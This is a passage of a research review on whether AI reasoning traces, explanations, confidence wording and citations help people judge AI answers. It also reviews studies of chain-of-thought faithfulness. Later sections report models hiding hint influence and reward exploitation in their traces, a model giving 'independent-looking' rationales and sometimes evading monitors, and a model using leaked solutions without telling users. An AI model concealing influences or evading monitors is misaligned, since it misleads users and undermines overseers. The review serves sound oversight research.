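*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used LSAT problems and GPT-5, but found a large benefit from explanations. In the study, 80 science and engineering students worked on ten problems and saw GPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. Some also saw an explanation by GPT-5, an explanation by human experts, or the probability that GPT-5 gave each option.

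| Display | Accepted right answers (H) | Corrected wrong answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

To correct a wrong answer, students had to both reject it and choose the right option, so wrong-answer acceptance (F) could be well below the share of wrong answers they failed to correct. Still, a display that only made students more willing to accept GPT-5's answers would have reduced corrections. GPT-5's explanations raised acceptance of its right answers and helped students correct its wrong ones. This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that AI-written reasoning can improve people's judgement.

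The experiment had only 20 students per display. Treating every response as independent gives 95% intervals of roughly 16 to 37 points for the rise in H and 5 to 35 points for the rise in corrections. Each student saw the same four wrong answers, so the rise in corrections could depend on a few explanations with unusually visible mistakes. The paper also reports identical test statistics for corrections and for problems solved, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

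Cohen and colleagues found a gain of 24 percentage points from explanations, while Fernandes and colleagues found essentially no benefit from summaries. The reason for the difference is unclear. Payment may have contributed, since Cohen and colleagues paid students for each right answer, which gave the students more reason to read carefully. Language may also have mattered. Cohen and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and paid in Israeli shekels, so many students were probably reading English as a second language, and GPT-5's explanations may have helped them understand the problems themselves. These students also had a lot of room to improve. Those who saw only GPT-5's answers solved 48.5% of the problems, fewer than the 60% they would have got by copying every answer, whereas Fernandes and colleagues' answer-only group had already done better than the model.

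The explanations may also have contained more useful information than the summaries. GPT-5's explanations worked much better than the experts' explanations of the same answers, so an explanation's effect evidently depended on its content. The probabilities were less useful because GPT-5 often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

### Visual puzzles

Explanations did not help in two experiments by Cohen and colleagues, in which people solved visual puzzles by choosing the panel missing from a grid of shapes. In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced a specialised vision model or text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model.

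Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence, rated from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation did not improve accuracy either when the AI was right or when it was wrong. The experiment had no group that considered the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from the repetition alone.

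The second experiment gave 100 students ten puzzles, of which the AI answered six correctly. Students who saw Claude's explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities from the vision model accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The differences between displays were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that explanations made students worse at catching errors. None of the additional displays measurably improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone.

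Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words help more with verbal arguments than with shapes because readers can compare them directly with the text of the problem. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. But the visual and verbal experiments also used different models and explanations, so they can't show that the type of problem caused the difference.

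### Reassuring text without evidence

Some displayed "thinking" contains no reasoning about the problem. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. For some participants, a panel describing the chatbot's intentions appeared for five seconds before the reply. One version promised expert guidance based on evidence and psychological studies, and another promised empathy. The chatbot generated its suggestions with the same prompt in every group.

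The panel with the promise of expertise raised the average rating for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. One participant wrote that it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". But nothing in the design made the advice more reliable when the panel appeared. The panel worked almost purely as a cue to trust the advice, since it gave no evidence about the quality of the particular suggestion.

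The effect on trust is uncertain. Only one of the four rating items was about trust, and the others were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of its competence did not differ significantly between groups. People who saw a panel also waited five seconds for it, and some described the pause as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully. The experiment had no right or wrong advice, so it shows a change in how people perceived the chatbot, but not whether they relied on it too much.

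*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one sentence about the model's confidence changes how often people accept its answers. The researchers showed 68 people answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, along with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted error. Some reasoning ended by stating that the model was certain, some by stating that it was unsure, and some with neither statement. People accepted 96% of answers with the confident statement, 91% with no statement and 84% with the uncertain one. The researchers varied these statements independently of whether the reasoning was sound, so the statements gave readers no information about its soundness.

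Sun and colleagues also varied when people saw the reasoning. Acceptance was 89% when the reasoning appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay and 88% when people had to press a button to see it. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The experiment also had no group without access to the reasoning. The planted errors were in the reasoning, not the answers, so these acceptance rates do not measure whether people accept wrong answers.

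### Arguments in conversation

In one experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct. This is related evidence about the effect of arguments, although conversations also let people ask questions and raise objections. Across its experiments, the paper found only limited evidence that arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones. This advantage appeared only when people were already very confident in their own answers.

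People could read and question the assistants' arguments with or without feedback, but they learned which assistant to believe only when they were told the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, an assistant with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the paper treats the two assistants as equally persuasive.

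## Whether readers find errors in displayed reasoning

A reasoning trace can help readers avoid accepting a wrong answer only if they notice the flaws in the reasoning. Acceptance rates don't directly measure whether they do, because someone can reject an answer without seeing a flaw, or see a flaw and accept the answer anyway. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the reasoning and ask people to find them, or compare how people respond to sound and flawed versions.

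### A wrong step under a right answer

In the Miami question that Sun and colleagues used, the model answered that the city is not on the American West Coast. The flawed version of its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Miami is in California, one of the main West Coast states.
2. Even so, a look at the map puts it on the Atlantic, so it can't be a West Coast city.
3. The answer is therefore no.

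Step 1 is false and step 2 conflicts with it, but the conclusion is right. Across all the questions, people accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. Each figure comes from 204 judgements, so the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 14 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues changed only the reasoning, so the answers were apparently always right, and both figures measure how often people accepted right answers (H). The flawed reasoning therefore made people reject more right answers. In this experiment, doubting an answer because its reasoning was bad only led to mistakes, though such doubt is usually sensible.

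The 8-point drop suggests that some readers noticed the flaws, but it doesn't show how many. Someone who saw Miami placed in California and knew that it is in Florida would still accept the answer. One participant wrote that they would distrust an answer after seeing "something wrong in one of the steps", but others may have relied on what they already knew. The researchers also asked people whether the reasoning was correct, which would measure detection more directly, but their published results don't include the responses.

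### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied errors directly in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed 800 American online workers one everyday scenario each, with a picture, a short description, a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the verdicts were wrong, meaning that they didn't match the majority judgement recorded in the dataset.

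The reasoning either was sound or contained one of three flaws. To create an omission, the researchers removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote such a sentence to conflict with an earlier one. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was not in the picture or the description.

Participants then answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

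| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Averaged over right and wrong verdicts, people reported an error in 39.5% of cases with an omission, 68.5% with a contradiction and 64.5% with a hallucination. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound.

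People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, but mostly because they were more suspicious in general. Adding a contradiction raised error reports by 51 points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. For omissions, the increases were 27 and 21 points. With about 100 people in each group, such small differences between right and wrong verdicts could easily be due to chance. Many people who disliked a verdict apparently assumed that the reasoning behind it was faulty.

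Omissions are hard to see because they leave nothing wrong on the page. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a hallucination by looking at the picture. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument needs and notice that it's missing. People often leave out obvious premises, so a gap doesn't look unusual. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention.

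The question's wording may also have lowered the figure for omissions, since a reader could notice a gap without considering it a "factual or logical error". A test with an AI model as the judge suggests that wording can matter greatly. Given the same general question as the participants, the model caught 31% of omissions. When the prompt defined the three kinds of flaw, the model caught 79%, and its false-alarm rate on sound reasoning stayed at 20%. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but also raised false alarms to 50%. People might also find more omissions if they knew to look for them, perhaps with a similar rise in false alarms.

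It is unclear how often current models leave out important steps. An AI judge checked 150 explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found a flaw in 19% to 26%, depending on the prompt used to produce the explanation. But the judge also flagged 20% of explanations that people had checked and found to be sound, so many of the flaws it found may not have been real.

### Why trust followed the verdict

Participants' trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning. When the reasoning was sound, trust was 4.45 for a right verdict and 1.97 for a wrong one. Participants trusted a system that invented details but reached the right verdict (3.02) more than one that reasoned soundly to a wrong verdict. Agreement and trust correlated at 0.82 across all participants and at 0.72 among those who saw right verdicts.

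This pattern is partly reasonable. The trust question was whether the system could judge similar cases without review, and a verdict that seems plainly wrong is a good reason to say no. Most people have their own opinion about an everyday moral question, so they can judge the verdict without reading the reasoning. But Park and colleagues overstate this when they suggest that trust reflects agreement with the verdict "rather than the fidelity of its reasoning", since a contradiction lowered trust by 1.35 points even when the verdict was right.

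The pattern is more worrying for questions that readers can't answer themselves. Someone who can't do an integral has no answer to compare with the model's, so they need the trace to find mistakes. Someone who has an opinion may stop checking once the model agrees with it. The experiment is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that agreement causes people to check less, because noticing an error could also make them less likely to agree with the model.

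Park and colleagues also counted trials in which people reported no error in flawed reasoning but rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. This happened in 27.5% of trials with an omission and 14.5% of those with a contradiction. An appendix gives much higher figures for omissions, 42% when the verdict was right and 35% when it was wrong, but does not explain why they are higher. Omissions led to more of these cases in both sets of figures, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The measure also includes people who missed a flaw but agreed with a right verdict, which is not overreliance.

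### Confident and hesitant wording

Park and colleagues wrote each piece of reasoning in three tones. The confident version used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", the neutral version "likely", and the hedged version "might" and "perhaps". The content was otherwise the same.

| Tone | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
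|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% | 3.58 | 1.78 |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% | 3.54 | 1.76 |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% | 3.60 | 1.67 |

Confident wording reduced error reports by about 9 points on average. If a third of the participants saw each tone, the 95% interval is roughly 0 to 17 points. Park and colleagues describe this as weaker error detection, but the percentages match averages that include the sound reasoning, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as real detections. It did not raise trust, and average agreement was slightly lower than with neutral wording. These figures therefore provide little support for the paper's conclusion that confident tones "inflate reliance".

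The closing statements of certainty or doubt in Sun and colleagues' experiment had a clearer effect. People rated their trust in the information 4.14 out of 5 with a statement of certainty and 3.75 with one of doubt. Their confidence in their own decisions was 5.96 out of 7 with certainty and 5.31 with doubt. The statements changed acceptance by 12 points and the planted flaws changed it by 8, but that 4-point difference could easily be chance.

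The two experiments may have had different results because readers are less likely to overlook an explicit statement of doubt than a "perhaps" in the middle of a paragraph. The tasks also differed: people judging a moral question could rely on their own views, while people checking a fact they didn't know had more reason to use the model's stated confidence. Relying on that confidence would be sensible if the model sounded more confident when it was more likely to be right, but in both experiments the researchers chose the wording independently of whether the reasoning was sound.

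Hesitant wording may help people reject bad advice. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people doing a board task accepted wrong moves 20.7 percentage points less often with hedged advice than in a comparison condition, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The hedged advice also seemed much less confident to them. They may have accepted fewer wrong moves just because they were more cautious about all moves. However, there was no detectable difference in how well people told right moves from wrong ones between the hedged condition and one with a visible board, which had led to better decisions than generic advice.

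### Plain steps and more elaborate layouts

The layout of the reasoning might also make errors easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 students at Oregon State University. GPT-5 wrote solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning, and the researchers planted one error each in some of the solutions. The students could pick the step with the error, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell.

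| Format | Flagged flawed reasoning | Picked the right step | Flagged sound reasoning | Found it most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 people |
| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 people |
| A series of sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 people |
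| A general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 people |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | No one |
| No instruction to reason | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 people |

The second column counts only cases where students picked a step, and the flagged cases include those where they couldn't tell.

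Lim and colleagues conclude that plain reasoning works best, while people prefer formats that work less well. Plain reasoning and the plan format differ in how often readers found the right step, and this difference is unlikely to be chance if each response is independent (p is about 0.004). But this is one of many possible comparisons among six formats. The difference in false alarms is only three responses, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time. Only two more people preferred the plan format than preferred plain reasoning.

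The errors in the two formats may also have differed in difficulty. None of the 12 students who found the faulty step in the plan format chose the error type that the researchers had assigned to it, compared with 10 of the 21 who found the faulty step in plain reasoning. An error in a plan can also reappear when the model carries out the plan, which would make it harder to say which step is wrong. The plan format's low score may therefore reflect ambiguous errors as well as a confusing layout.

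Students noticed over 90% of the flaws in every format, but the experiment made this unusually easy. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and each student saw all six versions of the same problem, some flawed and some sound. Students could often have found an error by noticing that a number or fact differed between versions, whereas a user of an AI assistant normally has only one version.

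Lim and colleagues measured students' trust on separate problems, using only solutions with right answers. Students were most willing to rely on plain reasoning, rating it 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for the plan format. Because the answers were always right, these ratings can't show whether the trust was warranted. Lim and colleagues also warn of high trust combined with little willingness to verify, but on average their students leaned towards verifying the reasoning in every format.

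### What share of flaws readers catch

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to judge ten solutions to school arithmetic problems and find the wrong step in any that contained an error. Each solution had four to seven steps. The students saw each problem only once, which makes the study a useful cross-check. Those who saw ordinary text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly and identified the wrong step in 66.1% of cases.

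Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The overall score implies that students caught between about 71% of the flawed solutions, if they judged every sound one correctly, and about 82%, if they judged every sound one incorrectly.

These results suggest that people asked to check a few lines of reasoning on a familiar subject catch roughly 70% to 80% of visible mistakes. They are much worse at noticing missing steps. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people reported an error in 39.5% of cases with an omission and 15.5% of cases with no flaw, so the omission raised the rate by only about 24 percentage points.

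A typical user probably catches fewer flaws than the participants in these studies, who all knew they were looking for errors. Nearly every solution that Zhou and colleagues' students read contained an error. Someone using an accurate assistant may stop checking after reading many sound traces in a row, and many users never open the trace.

Real traces are also much longer than the planted examples. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for traces that run from dozens of steps to over a hundred. Before designing it, the researchers asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a sample trace. Several found it too long, and four said they couldn't follow the conclusions back to their premises. Models also correct themselves, so a reader who finds a mistake has to check whether the model fixed it later.

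Hesitations in a real trace might serve as a warning, but readers interpret them in different ways. In *ReTrace* (2025), some participants had more doubts after seeing a model repeatedly check itself, while most others linked their trust to how well they understood the reasoning. People who read the raw traces judged 17 of 18 answers correctly, but the questions were easy to verify. On the much harder exam problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 54% of wrong answers whether or not they saw the trace. No experiment described here measures what share of naturally occurring flaws people notice in long traces during ordinary use.

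False alarms also make a trace less useful. The earlier worked example assumed a reader who never saw flaws that weren't there, and for that reader, noticing a flaw lowered the chance that the answer was right from 80% to 33%. If readers reported errors at the rates Park and colleagues found for reasoning with omissions and for sound reasoning, the chance would be about 73% when they reported an error and 82% when they didn't. Out of 100 traces, they would correctly flag about 5 flawed ones and wrongly flag about 14 sound ones.

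## Whether displayed reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A trace can be sound at every step and still not describe how the model reached its answer, so a reader who finds no mistake in it may wrongly conclude that it does. For example, a model might choose option A because of a clue in the question, then write a correct derivation of A. The derivation would be unfaithful, because it does not report what produced the answer, but anyone who could follow it would still have good grounds for accepting A. A trace can also be faithful but describe a poor method, as may be the case when it gives a professor's opinion as the only reason for choosing C.

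Faithfulness matters most to readers who can't check the argument. They can use the trace only as a report of how the model reached its answer, and that report is of little use if it omits what determined the answer.

### Testing faithfulness with hints

Researchers can rarely observe what produced an answer, so they add an influence of their own and see whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

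1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model changes its answer to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure or example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. According to Young, these features systematically changed models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

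Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested two models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of hint to academic and graduate-level science questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Traces that left out these hints tended to be longer than those that acknowledged them, so a long trace was not a sign of full disclosure. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

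Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways, which sometimes gave very different results:

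| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by Claude judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

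The second method counted any trace that contained certain words, such as "professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Nearly every trace in the second row therefore seems to have mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A mention alone could still warn an attentive reader.

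Some answers may also have changed by chance. In a sixth test, Young added no text but reordered the options so that the target came first. Answers changed to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. If as many answers changed by chance in the test that cited the model's supposed earlier answer, 186 of those 650 cases involved no influence to acknowledge. The acknowledgement rate among the remaining cases could then be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

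The wording of the hints probably matters too. R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Yanda Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the tests. A faithfulness rate therefore describes a model's response to particular hints and can't be applied directly to ordinary questions.

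Users who saw only the final answers would have learned much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap could also arise because final answers normally omit most of the reasoning.

### Tests of newer commercial models

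OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, called a monitor, reads the trace and answers a question about what the first model did. In one kind of test, the monitor must determine whether inserted information influenced the answer. Averaged across all the tests, monitors did worse with Astra's traces than with those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often.

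In Patient Opinion, a test on health questions, the decline persisted even with longer traces. The inserted information shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". However, Astra's final answers cited the inserted information more often than Sol's did. That is an improvement for users, who see the answer but not the full trace.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a related test of final messages. Anthropic gave the model coding tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. It is unclear whether this is a share of all tasks or only of those in which the model found the solution. The copied code may work, but a user who thinks the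 model wrote it unaided could trust the model too much on the next task.

Anthropic also scores "unfaithful thinking", but defines it as behaviour in the trace that would surprise someone who had seen only the output. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. This measure would miss an influence that appears in neither the trace nor the answer, which is what hint tests are designed to detect.

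### Right answers after invalid steps

A trace can also be wrong about the problem itself. Errors in ordinary prose are hard to count reliably, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes. They trained small models from scratch to write out the steps of A*, a standard route-finding method, and then give a route. A program checked whether every step followed the rules of A* and whether the final route matched the steps.

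Models often gave a correct route after an invalid reasoning trace. One model, trained on cave-like mazes, solved 56.2% of new mazes of the same kind, and 19% of its correct routes followed invalid traces. Another model, trained with each maze paired with the trace for a different maze, solved 89.1% of the mazes but produced no valid traces.

Models solved 79.9% of a second kind of maze after training with correct traces, 83.3% after training with mismatched traces, and only 10.0% after training without traces. Writing text before the answer clearly helped, but the text didn't have to describe the right maze.

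Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace is not a reliable predictor of a correct answer. But they mostly report how often correct answers have valid traces, while a reader also needs to know how often wrong answers do. Their published rates allow this to be calculated. The table covers 5,000 test mazes of five kinds and the model trained on cave-like mazes, before and after reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that improved its answers:

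| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45% | 68% |
| Valid traces among correct answers | 86% | 48% |
| Valid traces among wrong answers | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a correct answer when the trace is valid | 97% | 99% |
| Chance of a correct answer when the trace is invalid | 10% | 53% |

A valid trace was therefore excellent evidence of a correct answer both before and after the extra training. This is largely a matter of definition, because a trace counted as valid only if it reached the goal by legal steps and matched the route given, which is close to a proof. But the share of answers with invalid traces that were wrong fell from 90% before the extra training to slightly under half afterwards. These were tiny models working on mazes, but the results show that training can improve answers while making faulty reasoning a less reliable sign of a wrong answer.

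Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found a similar gap when models answered questions about short texts. They trained small language models to write a two-step trace that classified the question and picked out the relevant facts. On one set of questions, about 72% of responses had a correct answer but an incorrect trace, and 23% had both correct. The same models answered over 96% of these questions correctly when trained without traces, so they evidently didn't need the steps.

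Bhambri and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between correct traces and correct answers. They tested models that they had trained to write incorrect traces, so the result provides little evidence about models trained normally.

### When a model needs to write out the steps

The best argument that a reasoning trace shows how the answer was reached is that some problems are too long to solve without one. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so in a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. When it does, the trace contains some of the working that produced the answer.

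Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. According to Young, how much the answer depended on the trace varied considerably by task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its trace from whether a mistake in the trace affects what the model writes next. A model might rely heavily on its trace and still recover from an error in it.

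OpenAI reports supporting evidence from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors, but when a task required written reasoning, it did not seem able to hide that reasoning in unrelated text. In tests without such instructions, longer traces were generally more informative, and access to traces helped the monitor considerably. The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, which describes monitoring traces as effective for detecting misbehaviour but possibly fragile as training methods change.

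A further experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues also supports the case for traces. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned language, to solve mazes with traces written in English. On one unfamiliar kind of maze, it solved 78.2% after training without traces, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with mismatched ones, so the content of the traces mattered a great deal. The researchers call these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, but mismatched traces no longer gave an advantage over training without traces.

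How much this helps an ordinary reader is less clear. The monitor in OpenAI's tests was a capable model checking for something specific, such as whether a hint had changed the result. A person reading about a medication or a tax rule usually doesn't know which hidden influence to look for. Models can also answer many everyday questions with little written reasoning, so the trace may contain little of what determined the answer.

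### What a summary adds and removes

Commercial assistants usually hide the reasoning and show the reader a summary of it. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a cheaper, less capable model typically writes this summary, which for Claude models is about a fifth as long as the reasoning and can omit the mathematics entirely.

A summary can omit an influence on the answer even when the full trace mentions it, which adds to any omissions already in the trace. If traces mention a hint in 70% of cases and the summarizer keeps, hypothetically, half of those mentions, users will see the hint in 35% of cases. A summarizer can also make the reasoning look better than it was by stating a tentative step as settled or connecting two steps that the trace left unconnected.

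Readers may judge a summary of a model's reasoning to be more complete than the full text. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate explanations of correct answers, with 25 people seeing each of four kinds. R1's full traces scored 3.33 out of 5 for having no major gaps, while GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them scored 4.54. The summaries also scored higher for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, at 4.53 against 3.31.

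GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries from R1's traces, so the summaries could not contain more of R1's reasoning than the traces did. People may have confused ease of reading with completeness, or they may have noticed gaps in the traces that the summaries hid. They also rated the full traces as much more mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.87 for the summaries. These ratings show that people preferred summaries, but the experiment did not test whether summaries helped them recognize wrong answers.

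### Whether people notice false explanations

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked whether people trust deliberately false explanations less. They had 99 people imagine being a news reporter and consider headlines suggested by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some suggestions came with the model's explanation of its choice, and others came with an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false.

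When people rated the suggestions one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of response (p = 0.60), and most agreed at least somewhat that they trusted the assistant. When they ranked suggestions side by side, they placed those with false explanations lower. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading explanations by comparison but are poor at doing so in isolation. Seeing one suggestion at a time is closer to normal use, since an assistant usually gives one answer with one explanation.

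But the experiment is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. The researchers assumed that the other explanations were genuine and did not check what had produced the headlines. An explanation written to be false may also be irrelevant or odd, and people could have ranked it lower for that reason alone. A carefully written unfaithful explanation might rank as high as a faithful one. There is also no single right headline, so the experiment measured how much trust people reported, not whether they accepted wrong answers.

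### How these failures affect a reader's evidence

Displayed reasoning is especially misleading when it omits an influence that came from the reader. People often include their own guess in a question, and a model that follows the guess may give what looks like an independent argument for it, so the reader counts the same opinion twice.

Young's results allow a rough estimate of how much deference weakens a model's agreement as evidence. Suppose a reader's guesses on four-option questions are right 60% of the time, and a model working independently is right 80% of the time. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its agreement raises the chance that the guess is right to about 95%. Young's models switched to the professor's wrong answer in 34% of runs. If the model switched to the reader's guess as often, whether the guess was right or wrong, its agreement would raise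 the chance to only about 76%. A trace that mentioned the guess could alert the reader to this, while one that gave an independent-looking argument would encourage them to believe the 95% figure. Readers can avoid the problem by leaving their guess out of the question.

A summarizer's omissions, by contrast, remove flaws that might have exposed a wrong answer. In the earlier worked example, a clean trace raised the chance of a right answer from 80% to 86% for a reader who noticed every flaw. If a summary hides half of the flaws, a clean display justifies only 83% confidence, even for that reader. If it hides all of them, confidence should stay at 80%, however convincing the summary is.

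## Citations in AI answers

A citation makes a claim easier to check, but this helps only if the reader opens the cited page and looks for the claim. The presence of a citation doesn't show that the page contains the claim.

### How visible citations affect trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations, shown as small numerals that revealed a web address on mouseover. For some people, the addresses were the top Google results for the text of the answer. For others, the researchers drew them at random from earlier participants' questions. The researchers added all the citations after GPT-4 had written the answers,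 so even the relevant ones were not its sources.

Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. This is consistent with people responding more to the presence of a citation than to the amount of evidence.

In Ding and colleagues' regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, a gain of only 0.13 points over no citations. The standard error of that gain is about 0.1, so random citations may have had no effect. The regression therefore gives little support to the abstract's claim that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random".

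Even that standard error is too small, because each person gave about ten ratings and the analysis treated them as if they came from different people. If two ratings by the same person correlated at 0.3, the true standard errors would be almost twice as large. The gain from relevant citations would still be barely statistically significant, but the difference between relevant and random citations would not.

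Ding and colleagues also looked at answers with random citations that people had hovered over, which showed them an irrelevant address. Trust in these answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations (p = 0.38), so the citations did not detectably raise trust. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +0.2, and people who hovered may have doubted the answer already, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing a bad address.

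A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans the answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine queries, on subjects from gun control to vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references and another saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. This effect is very small but probably real (p = 0.03 in a test that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person).

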